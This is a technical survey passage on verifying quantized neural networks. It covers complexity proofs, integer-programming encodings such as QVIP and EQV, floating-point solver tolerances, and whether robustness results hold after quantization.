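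Precision hinders verification as much as size does. The published times for 8 to 10 bits come from the older encoding and run to several hours per image. Henzinger and colleagues tested their simplifications only at 6 bits, so their effect on the 8-bit networks common in practice has not been measured. They concluded that using a single large formula has limits and suggested linking the encoding more closely to the solver.

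Other methods have verified integer networks faster than bit-vector encodings. Integer programming encodings from 2022 were about ten times faster in most tests. The range checks of Lechner and colleagues were also fast, even at 8 bits, but only on networks trained for such checks.

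## How hard bit-precise verification is, and what makes it so (2021–2026)

Verifiers for real-valued networks can handle much larger networks than bit-vector solvers can. This could be because the tools for quantized networks are less mature, or because the problem itself is harder. In the 2021 paper that introduced their faster encoding, Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, while verifying real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, a preprint from May, call it a misunderstanding to conclude from this that quantization makes verification harder.

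### Three classes of problems

Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to answer a question grows with the question's length in symbols.

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a network has a counterexample near a given image is such a problem, because the altered image is the certificate. Nobody knows a similarly short certificate that no counterexample exists, so a proof of robustness can be enormous.

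PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The standard example is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, such as "for every u there is an e such that exactly one of u and e is true". NEXPTIME contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

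Each class contains the one before it. NP and NEXPTIME are provably different, but nobody has proved that NP and PSPACE differ. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

### Why real-valued verification is NP-complete

The basic problem, called reachability, is to decide whether a given network has an input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. Searching for a counterexample to robustness means solving one such problem for each wrong label.

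The 2017 Reluplex paper claimed that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) agreed but found gaps in both halves of the proof. An expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), contains the full corrected proof.

To show that the problem is in NP, the older proof guessed an input and ran the network on it. But an input made of real numbers might take too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active. For a ReLU with weighted sum v and output y, the two cases are:

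- active: v ≥ 0 and y = v;
- inactive: v ≤ 0 and y = 0.

Once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear and the question becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial length. All of the difficulty therefore lies in choosing which ReLUs are active. A network with ten ReLUs needs at most 1,024 linear programs, and for any fixed number of ReLUs the problem takes polynomial time.

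To show that the problem is NP-hard, Sälzer and Lange translate formulas with three literals per clause into networks. The clause (p or ¬q or r) becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r)

This is 0 when p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0, the one assignment that violates the clause, and 1 for every other combination of zeros and ones. A real-valued input could also be 0.5, so each input needs a further check:

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

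The first two terms add up to the distance between x and ½, so the result is zero only if x is 0 or 1. The 2017 proof required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) to lie between 0 and ε, for some small ε, but every x from 0 to 1 passes that check. With the corrected check, a formula with m clauses is satisfiable exactly when some input makes every check return 0 and the clause outputs add up to m.

The problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Such a network can encode a Boolean formula with n variables. It takes n inputs between 0 and 1, adds up their distances from ½, and subtracts a term for each clause, such as ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r) for the clause "p or not q or r". The total reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The problem also stays NP-hard when every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive number or one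 fixed negative number.

### What the 2021 theorem assumes

The theorem of Henzinger and colleagues concerns a different kind of question:

- There is no condition on the inputs.
- The condition on the outputs is a bit-vector formula. It can apply "and", "or" and "not" to whole numbers, bit by bit, and test whether two results are equal.
- The description of the network gives bit widths, constants and shift amounts in binary. A neuron can therefore be 2ᵏ bits wide, although its width takes only k + 1 digits to write.

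The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into such questions. Take the formula "for every u there is an e such that (u or e) and (¬u or ¬e)". Two bits are enough, one for each value of u. The network produces the constant U = 01, which lists the values of u. An input E lists the matching values of e. For E = 10, the bitwise calculation is

(01 or 10) and (10 or 01) = 11

The result contains only ones, so the formula is true for both values of u. Swapping the quantifiers forces e to be the same for both values of u, so E can only be 00 or 11. These give 01 and 10, so the swapped formula is false.

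With three "for every" variables, the constants are 01010101, 00110011 and 00001111. The network builds these patterns by shifting a row of ones and adding or subtracting copies. It also forces each E to repeat wherever e is not allowed to depend on a variable. Some shift amounts in the printed proof are wrong, but they are easy to correct. With k "for every" variables, every neuron is 2ᵏ bits wide, or 1,048,576 bits for k = 20, yet the description of the network stays short.

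Checking whether a bit-vector formula of this kind can be satisfied is only NP-complete, so Henzinger and colleagues concluded that the extra difficulty comes from the quantized network. They suggested that this difficulty helps explain why tools for quantized networks lag behind. They also noted that the problem is in NEXPTIME and that their formulas can express more than the linear conditions common in practice.

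### Shifts and binary widths

Research on bit-vector logic shows where the difficulty comes from. Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere, in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding*, give the example of a formula asking whether x + y can differ from y + x for numbers with a million bits. The formula takes only a few lines, but bit-blasting turns it into a huge circuit. When widths are written in binary, the complexity depends on which operations a formula can use:

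| Operations besides equality | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Bitwise only | NP-complete |
| Bitwise, shift by one place | PSPACE-complete |
| Bitwise, shift by any constant | NEXPTIME-complete |

Without shifts, bits in different positions never interact, so a program can shorten the numbers to at most as many bits as the formula has symbols without changing whether the formula can be satisfied. Shifts connect the positions and make this shortening impossible. Even the full logic is in NP if widths are written in unary (a width of w as a row of w marks), because the formula is then at least as long as the numbers in it.

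A neuron with one input, a weight of 1 and a shift of c only shifts its input by c places. The networks in the 2021 theorem allow any c, written in binary, and the output condition supplies the bitwise operations, so the last row of the table applies and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, not just PSPACE-hard. Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2026 preprint mentions this.

### Five versions of the question

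Alsmann and colleagues separate the assumptions by defining five problems. One is reachability for rational networks with linear conditions, as above. In two others, the network is already quantized, and the conditions are either linear or bit-vector formulas. The remaining two use the same two types of condition, but start from a network with exact rational weights and a separate number format, to which the weights still have to be rounded. For example, a trained network might come with a note to run it at 16 bits. Writing the number 16 takes only five binary digits, although each value in that format takes 16 bits.

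The preprint gives the following results:

| Network and arithmetic | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, exact | NP-complete | – |
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate floating-point format, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate floating-point format, any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

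The second row has a simple proof. An already quantized network stores its weights at full width, so a million-bit network contains million-bit weights. An input is therefore never much longer than the question itself, and running the network is enough to check it. This puts the problem in NP for both types of condition. The problem is also NP-hard because the networks built from clauses need only the numbers 0, ½ and 1 and enough bits for their sums.

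Bit-vector conditions raise the complexity above NP only if the width is also a separate input written in binary. The 2021 proof relies on bit-vector conditions because it uses a single equality with a row of ones to check every position of an exponentially long number, whereas a linear inequality can only compare sizes.

Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase in complexity to the richer conditions, while Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the network. Both contribute, because the bitwise conditions check all bit positions at once and the network's shifts connect those positions. Neither factor explains why the bit-vector solvers were slow on image classifiers, since those networks had 6 to 10 bits and the robustness conditions were linear. Verification under such conditions is NP-complete with or without quantization.

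The preprint takes its PSPACE lower bound from the 2021 paper, but that paper's proof doesn't carry over directly because it shifts numbers by exponentially many places. With rational weights, a shift by 2ᵏ places requires a weight of (1/2)^(2ᵏ), which is exponentially long when written as a fraction. The lower bound still follows from the result of Fröhlich and colleagues for shifts by one place, which a weight of ½ with rounding down can perform.

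### Reading numbers digit by digit

For the matching upper bound, Alsmann and colleagues build a finite automaton that reads all the numbers together, one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest. It checks that the outputs are the ones the network computes for the inputs, and it needs to remember little more than the carries. For the sum 2a − b with a = 7 and b = 3, it works like this:

| Position | Digit of a | Digit of b | Carry in | Total | Digit of sum | Carry out |
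|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum, read from the bottom up, is 1011 in binary, or 11 in decimal. In this example the carry is always −1, 0 or 1, however many digits the numbers have.

Whether a ReLU is active depends on the sign of its sum, which comes last, so the automaton guesses the active ReLUs at the start and checks the guesses at the end. It handles rounding the same way. A bit-vector condition is easy to check because it compares digits at the same position.

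The automaton has exponentially many states, but each can be described briefly by a position counter, the carries and the guesses. A program can search for an accepted input by guessing one digit at a time and keeping only the current state, which takes polynomial memory. This puts the problem in PSPACE.

Floating-point addition first has to align the digits. To add 1.25 to 1.5 × 2¹⁰, the hardware shifts the digits of 1.25 ten places to the right. An automaton that reads both numbers digit by digit has to store those ten digits. With e exponent bits, the distance can approach 2ᵉ places, so the memory is no longer polynomial. If e is fixed, the longest distance is fixed too. For example, bfloat16 and 32-bit floating point both have 8 exponent bits and differ only in precision. For exponents of any width, Alsmann and colleagues can only guess a whole input of exponential length and check it,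 which places the problem in NEXPTIME. They leave open whether it is also NEXPTIME-hard. Alignment moves digits over long distances, and the same ability makes bit-vector logic NEXPTIME-complete.

The automaton clearly works for weights such as 2 and −1, but it is less clear that it works for a weight like 1/3, whose binary form 0.010101… fills the whole width of the format. When the weight and the input are both long, a digit of their product can depend on all the lower digits of the input, and the preprint does not explain how a small carry can store that information.

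### A gap in the linear case

Alsmann and colleagues give an incomplete proof that the problem is in NP for linear conditions and a separate format. They argue that if a suitable input exists, one of polynomial length exists too, citing the theorem that linear programs have short solutions. That theorem applies to exact arithmetic, but this network rounds its calculations.

A small network shows the problem. It has one input x and two outputs, ReLU(x − 1/3) and ReLU(1/3 − x), and both outputs must be 0. In exact arithmetic the solution is x = 1/3, which is short to write down. With four fractional bits and rounding to the nearest value, the network's 1/3 becomes 5/16, so the only solution is x = 5/16. If the format has a million fractional bits, its description can give that width in 20 binary digits, but the only solution has a million binary digits, so the promised short input does not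 exist. The preprint also assumes that rounding the weights takes polynomial time, but just writing down the rounded 1/3 would take a million digits.

The theorem may still be true. The long solution can be described briefly as "1/3 rounded to a million places", and a corrected proof could use such descriptions as certificates. The proof would have to show that a short description always exists and that a program can check it quickly.

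The preprint lists no journal or conference, so it may not have been peer reviewed. Its check that an input is 0 or 1 also has a misprint and, as written, returns ½ for x = 0. The version by Sälzer and Lange is correct. The gap does not affect the result for already quantized networks, the case closest to practice.

### Quantized graph networks

A graph neural network takes as input a graph with a list of numbers at each vertex, such as a map of power plants and substations. Each layer updates a vertex's numbers using their current values and the sum of its neighbours' numbers. With global readout, the update also uses the sum over all vertices. A verifier might have to check whether every power plant that the network classifies as essential has at least three substations. The graph can have any size, so there are infinitely many possible inputs even if every number has only a few bits.

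Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* that finding a counterexample is NEXPTIME-complete for quantized graph neural networks with readout. Earlier work had shown that the problem is PSPACE-complete without readout. Both the readout and the unlimited graph size contribute to the difficulty. Unlike in the 2021 theorem, the difficulty does not come from exponentially long numbers, because bit-widths are written in unary.

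The upper-bound proof sorts vertices into types according to which parts of the property and the network's computation hold there. There can be exponentially many types, and they have to be considered together because the global sum depends on how many vertices of each type the graph contains. Readout does not make the network much harder to run, since extra edges between all pairs of vertices have the same effect. If the number of vertices is limited in advance, the problem becomes NP-complete, and Chernobrovkin and colleagues built a prototype for this case. The unlimited problem cannot be in NP, because NP is proven to differ from NEXPTIME, though not from PSPACE.

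### Why rounding is hard in practice

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound verification of quantized networks is feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-valued solvers. That is too optimistic as a prediction of running times, because one NP-complete problem may be far harder than another for the available solvers, even though each translates into the other in polynomial time.

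Solvers for ReLU networks rely on each neuron having only two cases. In real arithmetic, the neuron in the running example outputs (2a − b)/4 when it is active and 0 when it is not, so choosing between the two cases makes it linear. The quantized neuron's output is a staircase with nine steps, from 0 to 8, and an 8-bit neuron can have 256. Henzinger and colleagues note that the number of steps grows exponentially with the bit width, which makes methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient.

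Even after the solver has decided that a quantized neuron is active, it still has to resolve the rounding. With the rounding inequalities from the opening section, a linear program allows any output from 2.5 to 3.25 for a sum of 11, although the true output is 3. Two neurons with identical weights always have the same output, but the linear program allows their outputs to differ by up to 0.75. If the next layer adds up the differences of 100 such pairs, the true total is 0, but the linear program allows a total of up to 75. In the real-valued network, these differences disappear once the solver has decided which neurons are active.

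A solver that removes this slack by case distinctions alone has to choose among the steps for each neuron. Ten ReLUs have at most 1,024 combinations of cases, while ten neurons with 4-bit outputs have up to 1.1 trillion combinations of values, and ten with 8-bit outputs have up to about 10²⁴. A good solver rules out most combinations without trying them, but it has far more to rule out for quantized neurons than for ReLUs.

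Whole-number inputs make verification hard even without activation functions. The clause (p or ¬q or r) is true when p + (1 − q) + r ≥ 1. If the inputs can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, setting them all to ½ satisfies every such inequality, and a linear program can answer any question about a purely linear network. But if the inputs must be 0 or 1, the same inequalities express the original satisfiability problem, so the result that a fixed number of ReLUs makes verification easy does not carry over to quantized networks.

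Quantization also helps a verifier in one way, because the upper clamp limits every neuron's output and stops errors in the estimated ranges from growing without bound. But the clamp adds another bend to the activation function, which makes linear approximations less accurate. Henzinger and colleagues therefore used plain intervals to compute the ranges.

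## Integer programming encodings of quantized networks (2022–2026)

An integer program stores each neuron's value in one integer variable, whereas a bit-vector formula needs a row of bits and a circuit of adders. Two groups switched from bit-vector formulas to integer programs in the second half of 2022: Mistry, Saha and Biswas in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2022), and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues in *QVIP* (2022). Each group claims to be the first. Narodytska and colleagues had already encoded binarized networks as integer programs, but an encoding of multi-bit neurons must also represent rounding and clamping.

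### The running neuron in whole numbers

The encoding of the neuron 2a − b starts with t = 2a − b + 2, which includes the 2 added for rounding. An integer r then holds the rounded result of dividing by 4:

4r ≤ t ≤ 4r + 3

These are the rounding inequalities from the opening section, rewritten for t, and only one r satisfies both. The lower clamp, y = max(0, r), needs a binary variable d, which is 1 when r passes through unchanged and 0 when the clamp acts:

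y ≥ r,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ r + 4(1 − d),  y ≤ 8d

| a | b | t | r | d | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, d cannot be 0, because y would then have to be at least 3 and at most 0. In the bottom row, d cannot be 1, because y would then have to be at least 0 and at most −1. The whole neuron takes one equation and six inequalities, compared with roughly 140 clauses after bit-blasting.

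The solver can also record partial information that the circuit of adders loses, such as the fact that r is at least 2 when a is at least 8 and b is at most 7.

### Why bounds matter

The constants 4 and 8 come from the range of r, which runs from −4 to 8 over all 256 inputs. A smaller input region allows smaller constants. If a and b may each change by up to 2 around a = 3, b = 5, then r lies between −1 and 2, and the last two inequalities become

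y ≤ r + (1 − d),  y ≤ 2d

Smaller constants help because the solver starts by letting d be a fraction. At r = 0 the true output is 0, but the original constants allow outputs up to 2.67 (at d = 1/3). The smaller constants reduce this limit to 0.67, while a constant of 1,000 in both places would allow outputs up to 500.

As in the bit-vector encoding, bounds often make the clamp, and therefore d, unnecessary. When a and b stay within 1 of a = 7, b = 3, y always equals r. When they stay within 1 of a = 2, b = 9, y is always 0, so the neuron can be removed from the problem. The upper clamp needs another binary variable only if r can exceed 15.

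### Rounding down with an offset

Mistry and colleagues encode networks that round down after a shift. They let the solver divide first, which gives a number η with a fractional part, and then look for an integer ζ with

η − offset ≤ ζ ≤ η

When 55 is shifted right by two places, η = 13.75. With an offset of 0.75, the integer ζ must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it is 13. These bounds come from dividing the inequalities 4r ≤ t ≤ 4r + 3 by 4. An offset below 0.75 would leave no possible value for ζ, which would exclude the corresponding input from the problem and possibly a counterexample with it. An offset of 1 would allow both 12 and 13 whenever η is exactly 13. For B-bit networks, Mistry and colleagues recommend a single offset of 1 − 2^(−2B), which is large enough for every shift in the network.

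When a sum overflows, it saturates at the largest or smallest value of the format. The paper's 8-bit examples clamp to the range from −256 to 255, which takes nine bits, but its general formula gives the correct −128 to 127.

Mistry and colleagues do not support wraparound overflow because it would be difficult to encode. An extra integer k can express it. For a value t before wrapping and a six-bit result w, the constraints are w = t − 64k and −32 ≤ w ≤ 31. But when the solver allows fractional k, w can take any value in its range, whatever t is.

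### A Boolean variable for every output value

QVIP, the tool of Zhang and colleagues, treats the rounded and clamped neuron as a staircase and gives each step its own Boolean variable. For the running neuron, let z = (2a − b)/4 and let v₀ to v₁₅ stand for the 16 values that a 4-bit output can take. With M as a very large constant, four constraints define the output y:

v₀ + v₁ + … + v₁₅ = 1

y = 0v₀ + 1v₁ + … + 15v₁₅

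z < 0.5v₀ + 1.5v₁ + … + 14.5v₁₄ + Mv₁₅

z ≥ −Mv₀ + 0.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + … + 14.5v₁₅

When a = 7 and b = 3, z is 2.75. Only v₃ fits, since it requires 2.5 ≤ z < 3.5, so y is 3.

Each neuron needs four constraints at any bit width, but the number of Boolean variables doubles with every added bit and reaches 256 at 8 bits. To reduce this number, QVIP first computes a range for each neuron and removes the steps outside it. For changes of up to 1 around a = 7, b = 3, only v₂, v₃ and v₄ remain. As with the simplified bit-vector formulas, the reduction shrinks as the permitted change grows.

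QVIP can also limit the number of changed pixels, the sum of all changes, or the Euclidean distance from the original image. For a Euclidean distance of r, the range formula printed in the paper lets each pixel change by only √r, although a single pixel can change by r if the others stay the same. A tool that used this formula could miss counterexamples. The comparison with the SMT verifier limits the largest change to any pixel, so this error does not affect it.

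Zhang and colleagues also search for the largest change that an image can withstand. Maximising the change directly with the solver worked only on small networks, so QVIP instead checks whether the network is robust to changes of different sizes. If the limit is 13, for example, it finds the network robust at 1 and 10 but not at 20, and then tries 15, 12, 13 and 14. With two hours per image, it found the limit for 68 of 100 MNIST images on a 6-bit network and for 59 on a 4-bit one. The limits averaged 9 and 5 respectively, excluding the unsolved images.

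### Speed on the same questions

Zhang and colleagues ran QVIP and the improved SMT verifier of Henzinger and colleagues on the same 6-bit networks and images. Each pixel could change by up to 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each tool used one thread and had two hours per question.

| Hidden layers and data | Questions | Answered by SMT | Answered by QVIP | SMT time | QVIP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, MNIST | 391 | 315 | 391 | 8,555 s | 14 s |
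| 100, MNIST | 393 | 108 | 366 | 6,996 s | 57 s |
| 64 and 32, MNIST | 196 | 24 | 122 | 24,142 s | 50 s |
| 64, Fashion-MNIST | 264 | 193 | 263 | 9,685 s | 24 s |

The times are totals for the questions that the SMT verifier answered. On these, QVIP was about 340 times faster overall. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many if-then-else operations in the bit-vector formulas slow the SMT solver.

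The table also suggests that the earlier SMT results may come from a smaller network than the one described. Henzinger and colleagues describe layers of 64 and 32 neurons, but the two networks that Zhang and colleagues took from them have a single layer of 64. On the single-layer MNIST network, the SMT verifier answered 315 questions, close to the published 318. On the network with both layers, it answered only one in eight.

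Mistry and colleagues also compared their encoding with the SMT verifier of Henzinger and colleagues, using a 180-second limit. Their encoding answered all 800 questions, while the SMT verifier timed out on 288. The average speedup was 15-fold on MNIST and 8.5-fold on Fashion-MNIST, far below QVIP's. One reason may be the time their Python program takes to build the constraints. On a benchmark of 500 questions about vehicle collisions, building them took about 1,033 seconds in total. Gurobi, the commercial solver that QVIP also uses, then usually needed a fraction of a second per question.

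The encoding by Mistry and colleagues also handled larger networks. They tested it on four 8-bit MNIST networks, two of which had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. It answered 290 of 315 questions with one thread and all 315 with eight, each within an hour (a minute for the smallest network). The bit-vector translation of Baranowski and colleagues answered none.

The SMT solver did better on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It timed out on 5 of the 180 questions, compared with 40 for the integer program on one thread and 20 on eight. But the integer program was 2.5 times faster on the questions it finished. Mistry and colleagues suggest that Gurobi sometimes gets stuck in the wrong part of the search, which would explain why running several differently configured searches at once halved the timeouts.

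### More bits, easier questions

The bit-vector solvers of Giacobbe and colleagues slowed down with every added bit, but QVIP did not. In tests using 28 threads on MNIST networks with layers of 64 and 32 neurons and changes of up to 6, QVIP answered 13 of 50 questions at 4 bits and 2 of 50 at 6 bits. At 8 and 10 bits it answered all 50, in about a second or less on average.

Zhang and colleagues found that networks with more bits were more robust, although all had an accuracy of about 97 per cent. Robustness is hardest to check when the permitted change is close to the largest one the network can withstand, so small changes are easier to check on a more robust network. Finer rounding probably helps as well. A rounding error in the hidden layers can reach 1/8 at 4 bits but only 1/128 at 8 bits, so the 8-bit activation function is much closer to a plain ReLU. Some of the difference could also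 be due to chance, because each setting has only one trained network.

### The arithmetic of PyTorch

Both encodings from 2022 assume scales that are powers of two. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, allows any real number as a scale, and weights that lead to different neurons can have different scales. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, encode this scheme. A neuron's value before rounding is

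v = z + c·n + b

where n is the whole-number sum of the products, z the output's zero point, b the bias, and c a constant that combines the scales of the weights, inputs and outputs. For the running neuron, c is 1/4 and z and b are 0. The rounded value q is the integer with

q − v ≤ 0.5 and v − q ≤ 0.5 − ε

A non-strict inequality with the small constant ε replaces a strict one, as in Marabou's treatment of the sign function. Huang and colleagues merge the ReLU into the clamp by raising the clamp's lower limit to the zero point. They also omit QVIP's Boolean variable for every output value, which they consider redundant.

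The tool EQV tries to avoid a full Gurobi search by first computing bounds for every neuron. It does this with a modified version of Marabou that treats each clamp as two ReLUs, so that existing methods for ReLU networks apply. Sometimes these bounds already prove robustness. If they do not, they still tighten the integer program and show that some neurons are always active or always inactive.

The other shortcut is to search for counterexamples with a method similar to PGD. To give the rounding step a slope of 1, EQV replaces round(x) with round(x) + x − x̄, where x̄ is a copy of x that the slope calculation treats as a constant. The value is still round(x), because x and x̄ cancel. Leaving out the rounding would also give a slope of 1, but later layers would receive the wrong values.

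Huang and colleagues tested each version on 100 MNIST images with a limit of 300 seconds. The table gives the number of timeouts.

| Hidden layers | Largest change | ILP alone | With bounds | With bounds and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 57 | 60 | 15 |
| 512 and 512 | 4 | 97 | 16 | 15 |
| 512 and 512 | 16 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Convolution, 4 channels | 4 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolution, 4 channels | 16 | 46 | 11 | 10 |

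Bounds help most when the permitted change is small and most images are robust, while the search helps most when the change is large and counterexamples are common. Many cases in between remain undecided. On the largest network, with 30 minutes per image, EQV left 11 per cent of images undecided at a permitted change of 4, 82 per cent at 8 and 92 per cent at 12. Running the ILP and bound computations on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10 per cent.

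The paper also reports that EQV outperforms QVIP by a wide margin, but the two tools verified different networks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, QVIP timed out on 30 of 100 images at a change of 4 on a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, QVIP answered every such question on an 8-bit network of the same layout, in 0.26 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues trained their network with quantization in mind, whereas Huang and colleagues used PyTorch's default static scheme, which quantizes a trained network. Differences between the networks could account for much of the gap. Huang and colleagues present the comparison only as a reference and did not test any SMT verifier.

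Later researchers applied similar methods to other questions. *QEBVerif* (2022) uses a mixed-integer program to bound the difference between a quantized network and its original, and *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) considers attackers who flip bits in the network rather than alter the image. In 2026, Debbas and colleagues enclosed rounding and clamping together in one sloping strip, which gives tighter bounds than handling them one after the other. They use the strip to bound quantization error, but a tool like EQV could also use the tighter bounds to shrink the constants in its integer program.

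### Exact constraints in a floating-point solver

Even an exact encoding can still give an inexact answer if the solver uses floating-point arithmetic. QVIP, EQV and the tool of Mistry and colleagues all rely on Gurobi, which uses floating-point arithmetic and accepts small constraint violations. By default, a solution may violate an inequality by up to 10⁻⁶, and an integer variable may be up to 10⁻⁵ away from a whole number. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes three verifiers based on mixed-integer programming only as "claimed to be sound and complete".

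The rounding constraint of Mistry and colleagues can fail in this way. When η is exactly 13, the recommended offset rules out ζ = 12 by a margin of only 2^(−2B). At 8 bits the margin is 0.000015, which is above the tolerance. At 10 bits it is 0.00000095, just below the tolerance, so Gurobi could accept the wrong value. They considered whether a floating-point variable can store the offset, but not whether the solver's tolerance exceeds the margin. Their tests used at most 8 bits and changed some of Gurobi's settings, so the default tolerance may not apply to them. The whole-number form 4r ≤ t ≤ 4r + 3 avoids the problem, because any wrong integer r violates one of the inequalities by at least 1.

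Large constants carry a similar risk. If M is a million, the constraint y ≤ Md allows y to reach 10 when d is 0.00001, which Gurobi accepts as 0. With the constant of 8 from the running example, y could reach only 0.00008. Tight bounds therefore make the answer more reliable as well as faster to find.

PyTorch's scales are harder to encode, because multiplying by a small number does not turn them into integers. If c is 0.3, v is always a multiple of 0.1, and ε = 0.1 works. If c is 0.299, a sum of 801 gives v = 239.499, and ε can be at most 0.001. With ε = 0.1, no integer q would satisfy both inequalities, so the encoding would exclude that input and the solver might wrongly report that the network is robust. Huang and colleagues note that a suitable ε always exists, since n is a whole number. For a scale with many digits, however, ε may have to be smaller than Gurobi's tolerance.

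Running the network on a counterexample reported by the solver shows whether it is real. If it is false, the solver can exclude that input and continue. A report of robustness cannot be checked this way, and it can be wrong. Tolerances by themselves only allow extra solutions, but rounding errors during the search can also lead the solver to discard a branch that contains a real counterexample.

An exact version of SCIP, the solver that Narodytska and colleagues used, addresses this by calculating with fractions, and it can write a certificate for a separate program to check. It is usually slower than floating-point solvers, and none of the three tools uses it. The alternative is to bit-blast the network and have a SAT solver write a proof, but this loses most of the speed gained from integer programming.

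## Whether a verified property survives quantization (2020–2026)

Exact solvers for quantized networks are slow, so it is tempting to verify the full-precision network and assume that the result still holds after rounding. A classifier with two inputs shows how this can go wrong. It gives label A the score 0.40x₁ and label B the score 0.35x₂, and it answers A when the difference is positive. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, A leads by 0.05. Rounding the two weights to a few fractional bits changes that lead:

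| Fractional bits | Rounded weights | Lead of A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | B |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.25 | A |
| 3 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0 | B |
| 4 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0 | B |
| 5 | 0.40625 and 0.34375 | 0.0625 | A |

Quantizing to 2 or 5 bits preserves the classifier's answer, but quantizing to 1, 3 or 4 bits does not. The 2-bit version works only because 0.40 happens to round up and 0.35 down.

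The same thing can happen when the weights need no rounding. Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network whose weights are all exact with one fractional bit. It gains and loses robustness as bits are added, because the hardware also rounds the intermediate results. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three.

### How often the verdict changed

Giacobbe and colleagues then measured the effect on their MNIST classifier. They checked the real-valued network with Reluplex and its 6- to 10-bit versions with their bit-vector encoding. The table covers the 244 images on which every check finished.

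| | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks robust | 66.4% | 84.8% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Only the real-valued network robust | 25.0% | 6.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Only the quantized network robust | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Neither robust | 5.3% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

Reluplex certified 223 images. For the 8-bit network, 7 of those certificates were wrong, and for the 6-bit network 61 were.

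The 6-bit figure probably reflects lost accuracy more than lost robustness. That network misclassifies 26.6 per cent of the unperturbed images, and its share of robust images is only 3.7 points below its accuracy. The gap is 3.3 points for the real-valued network and between 2.9 and 5.3 points at the other bit widths. The paper defines robustness relative to the network's own label, but the robustness figures follow accuracy so closely that the experiments seem to count every misclassified image as a failure. If so, an ordinary accuracy test would have found most of the 61 images.

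An accuracy test would not reveal that some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable to attack at 9 and 10, while others were vulnerable at 7 bits but robust at 8.

Counterexamples did not always carry over either. Between 6 and 20 per cent of the attacks that worked on the real-valued network failed on a quantized one, with the highest share at 9 and 10 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that networks with higher precision require more precisely targeted attacks. But the percentages are consistent with one to four failures among 13 to 20 images, too few to establish a trend. Attacking the quantized network directly with a gradient method was more reliable, but at 7 bits it still missed about four images that the solver could attack.

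Fairness changed too. For the network that predicts students' mathematics scores, the solver found the largest difference that gender alone could make to a prediction:

| | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 4.46 | 4.14 | 4.37 | 4.38 | 4.59 |
| Proved limit on the effect of gender | 22 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

The 6-bit network has a slightly smaller average error than the 10-bit one, but its worst case is seven points more unequal. The property worsened steadily as the number of bits fell, but this is only one network, and the robustness results show that the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

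### The margin condition

A proof about the real-valued network does carry over if the winning label leads by enough. Let y_c be the score of the winning label c and y_j the score of any other label j, and let ŷ_c and ŷ_j be the corresponding scores in the quantized network. Suppose that over the whole input region

- y_c − y_j is at least m for every other label j;
- no score differs between the two networks by more than e.

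In the worst case, quantization lowers the winner's score by e and raises a rival's by e:

ŷ_c − ŷ_j ≥ (y_c − e) − (y_j + e) ≥ m − 2e

So the label survives everywhere in the region if e is less than half of m.

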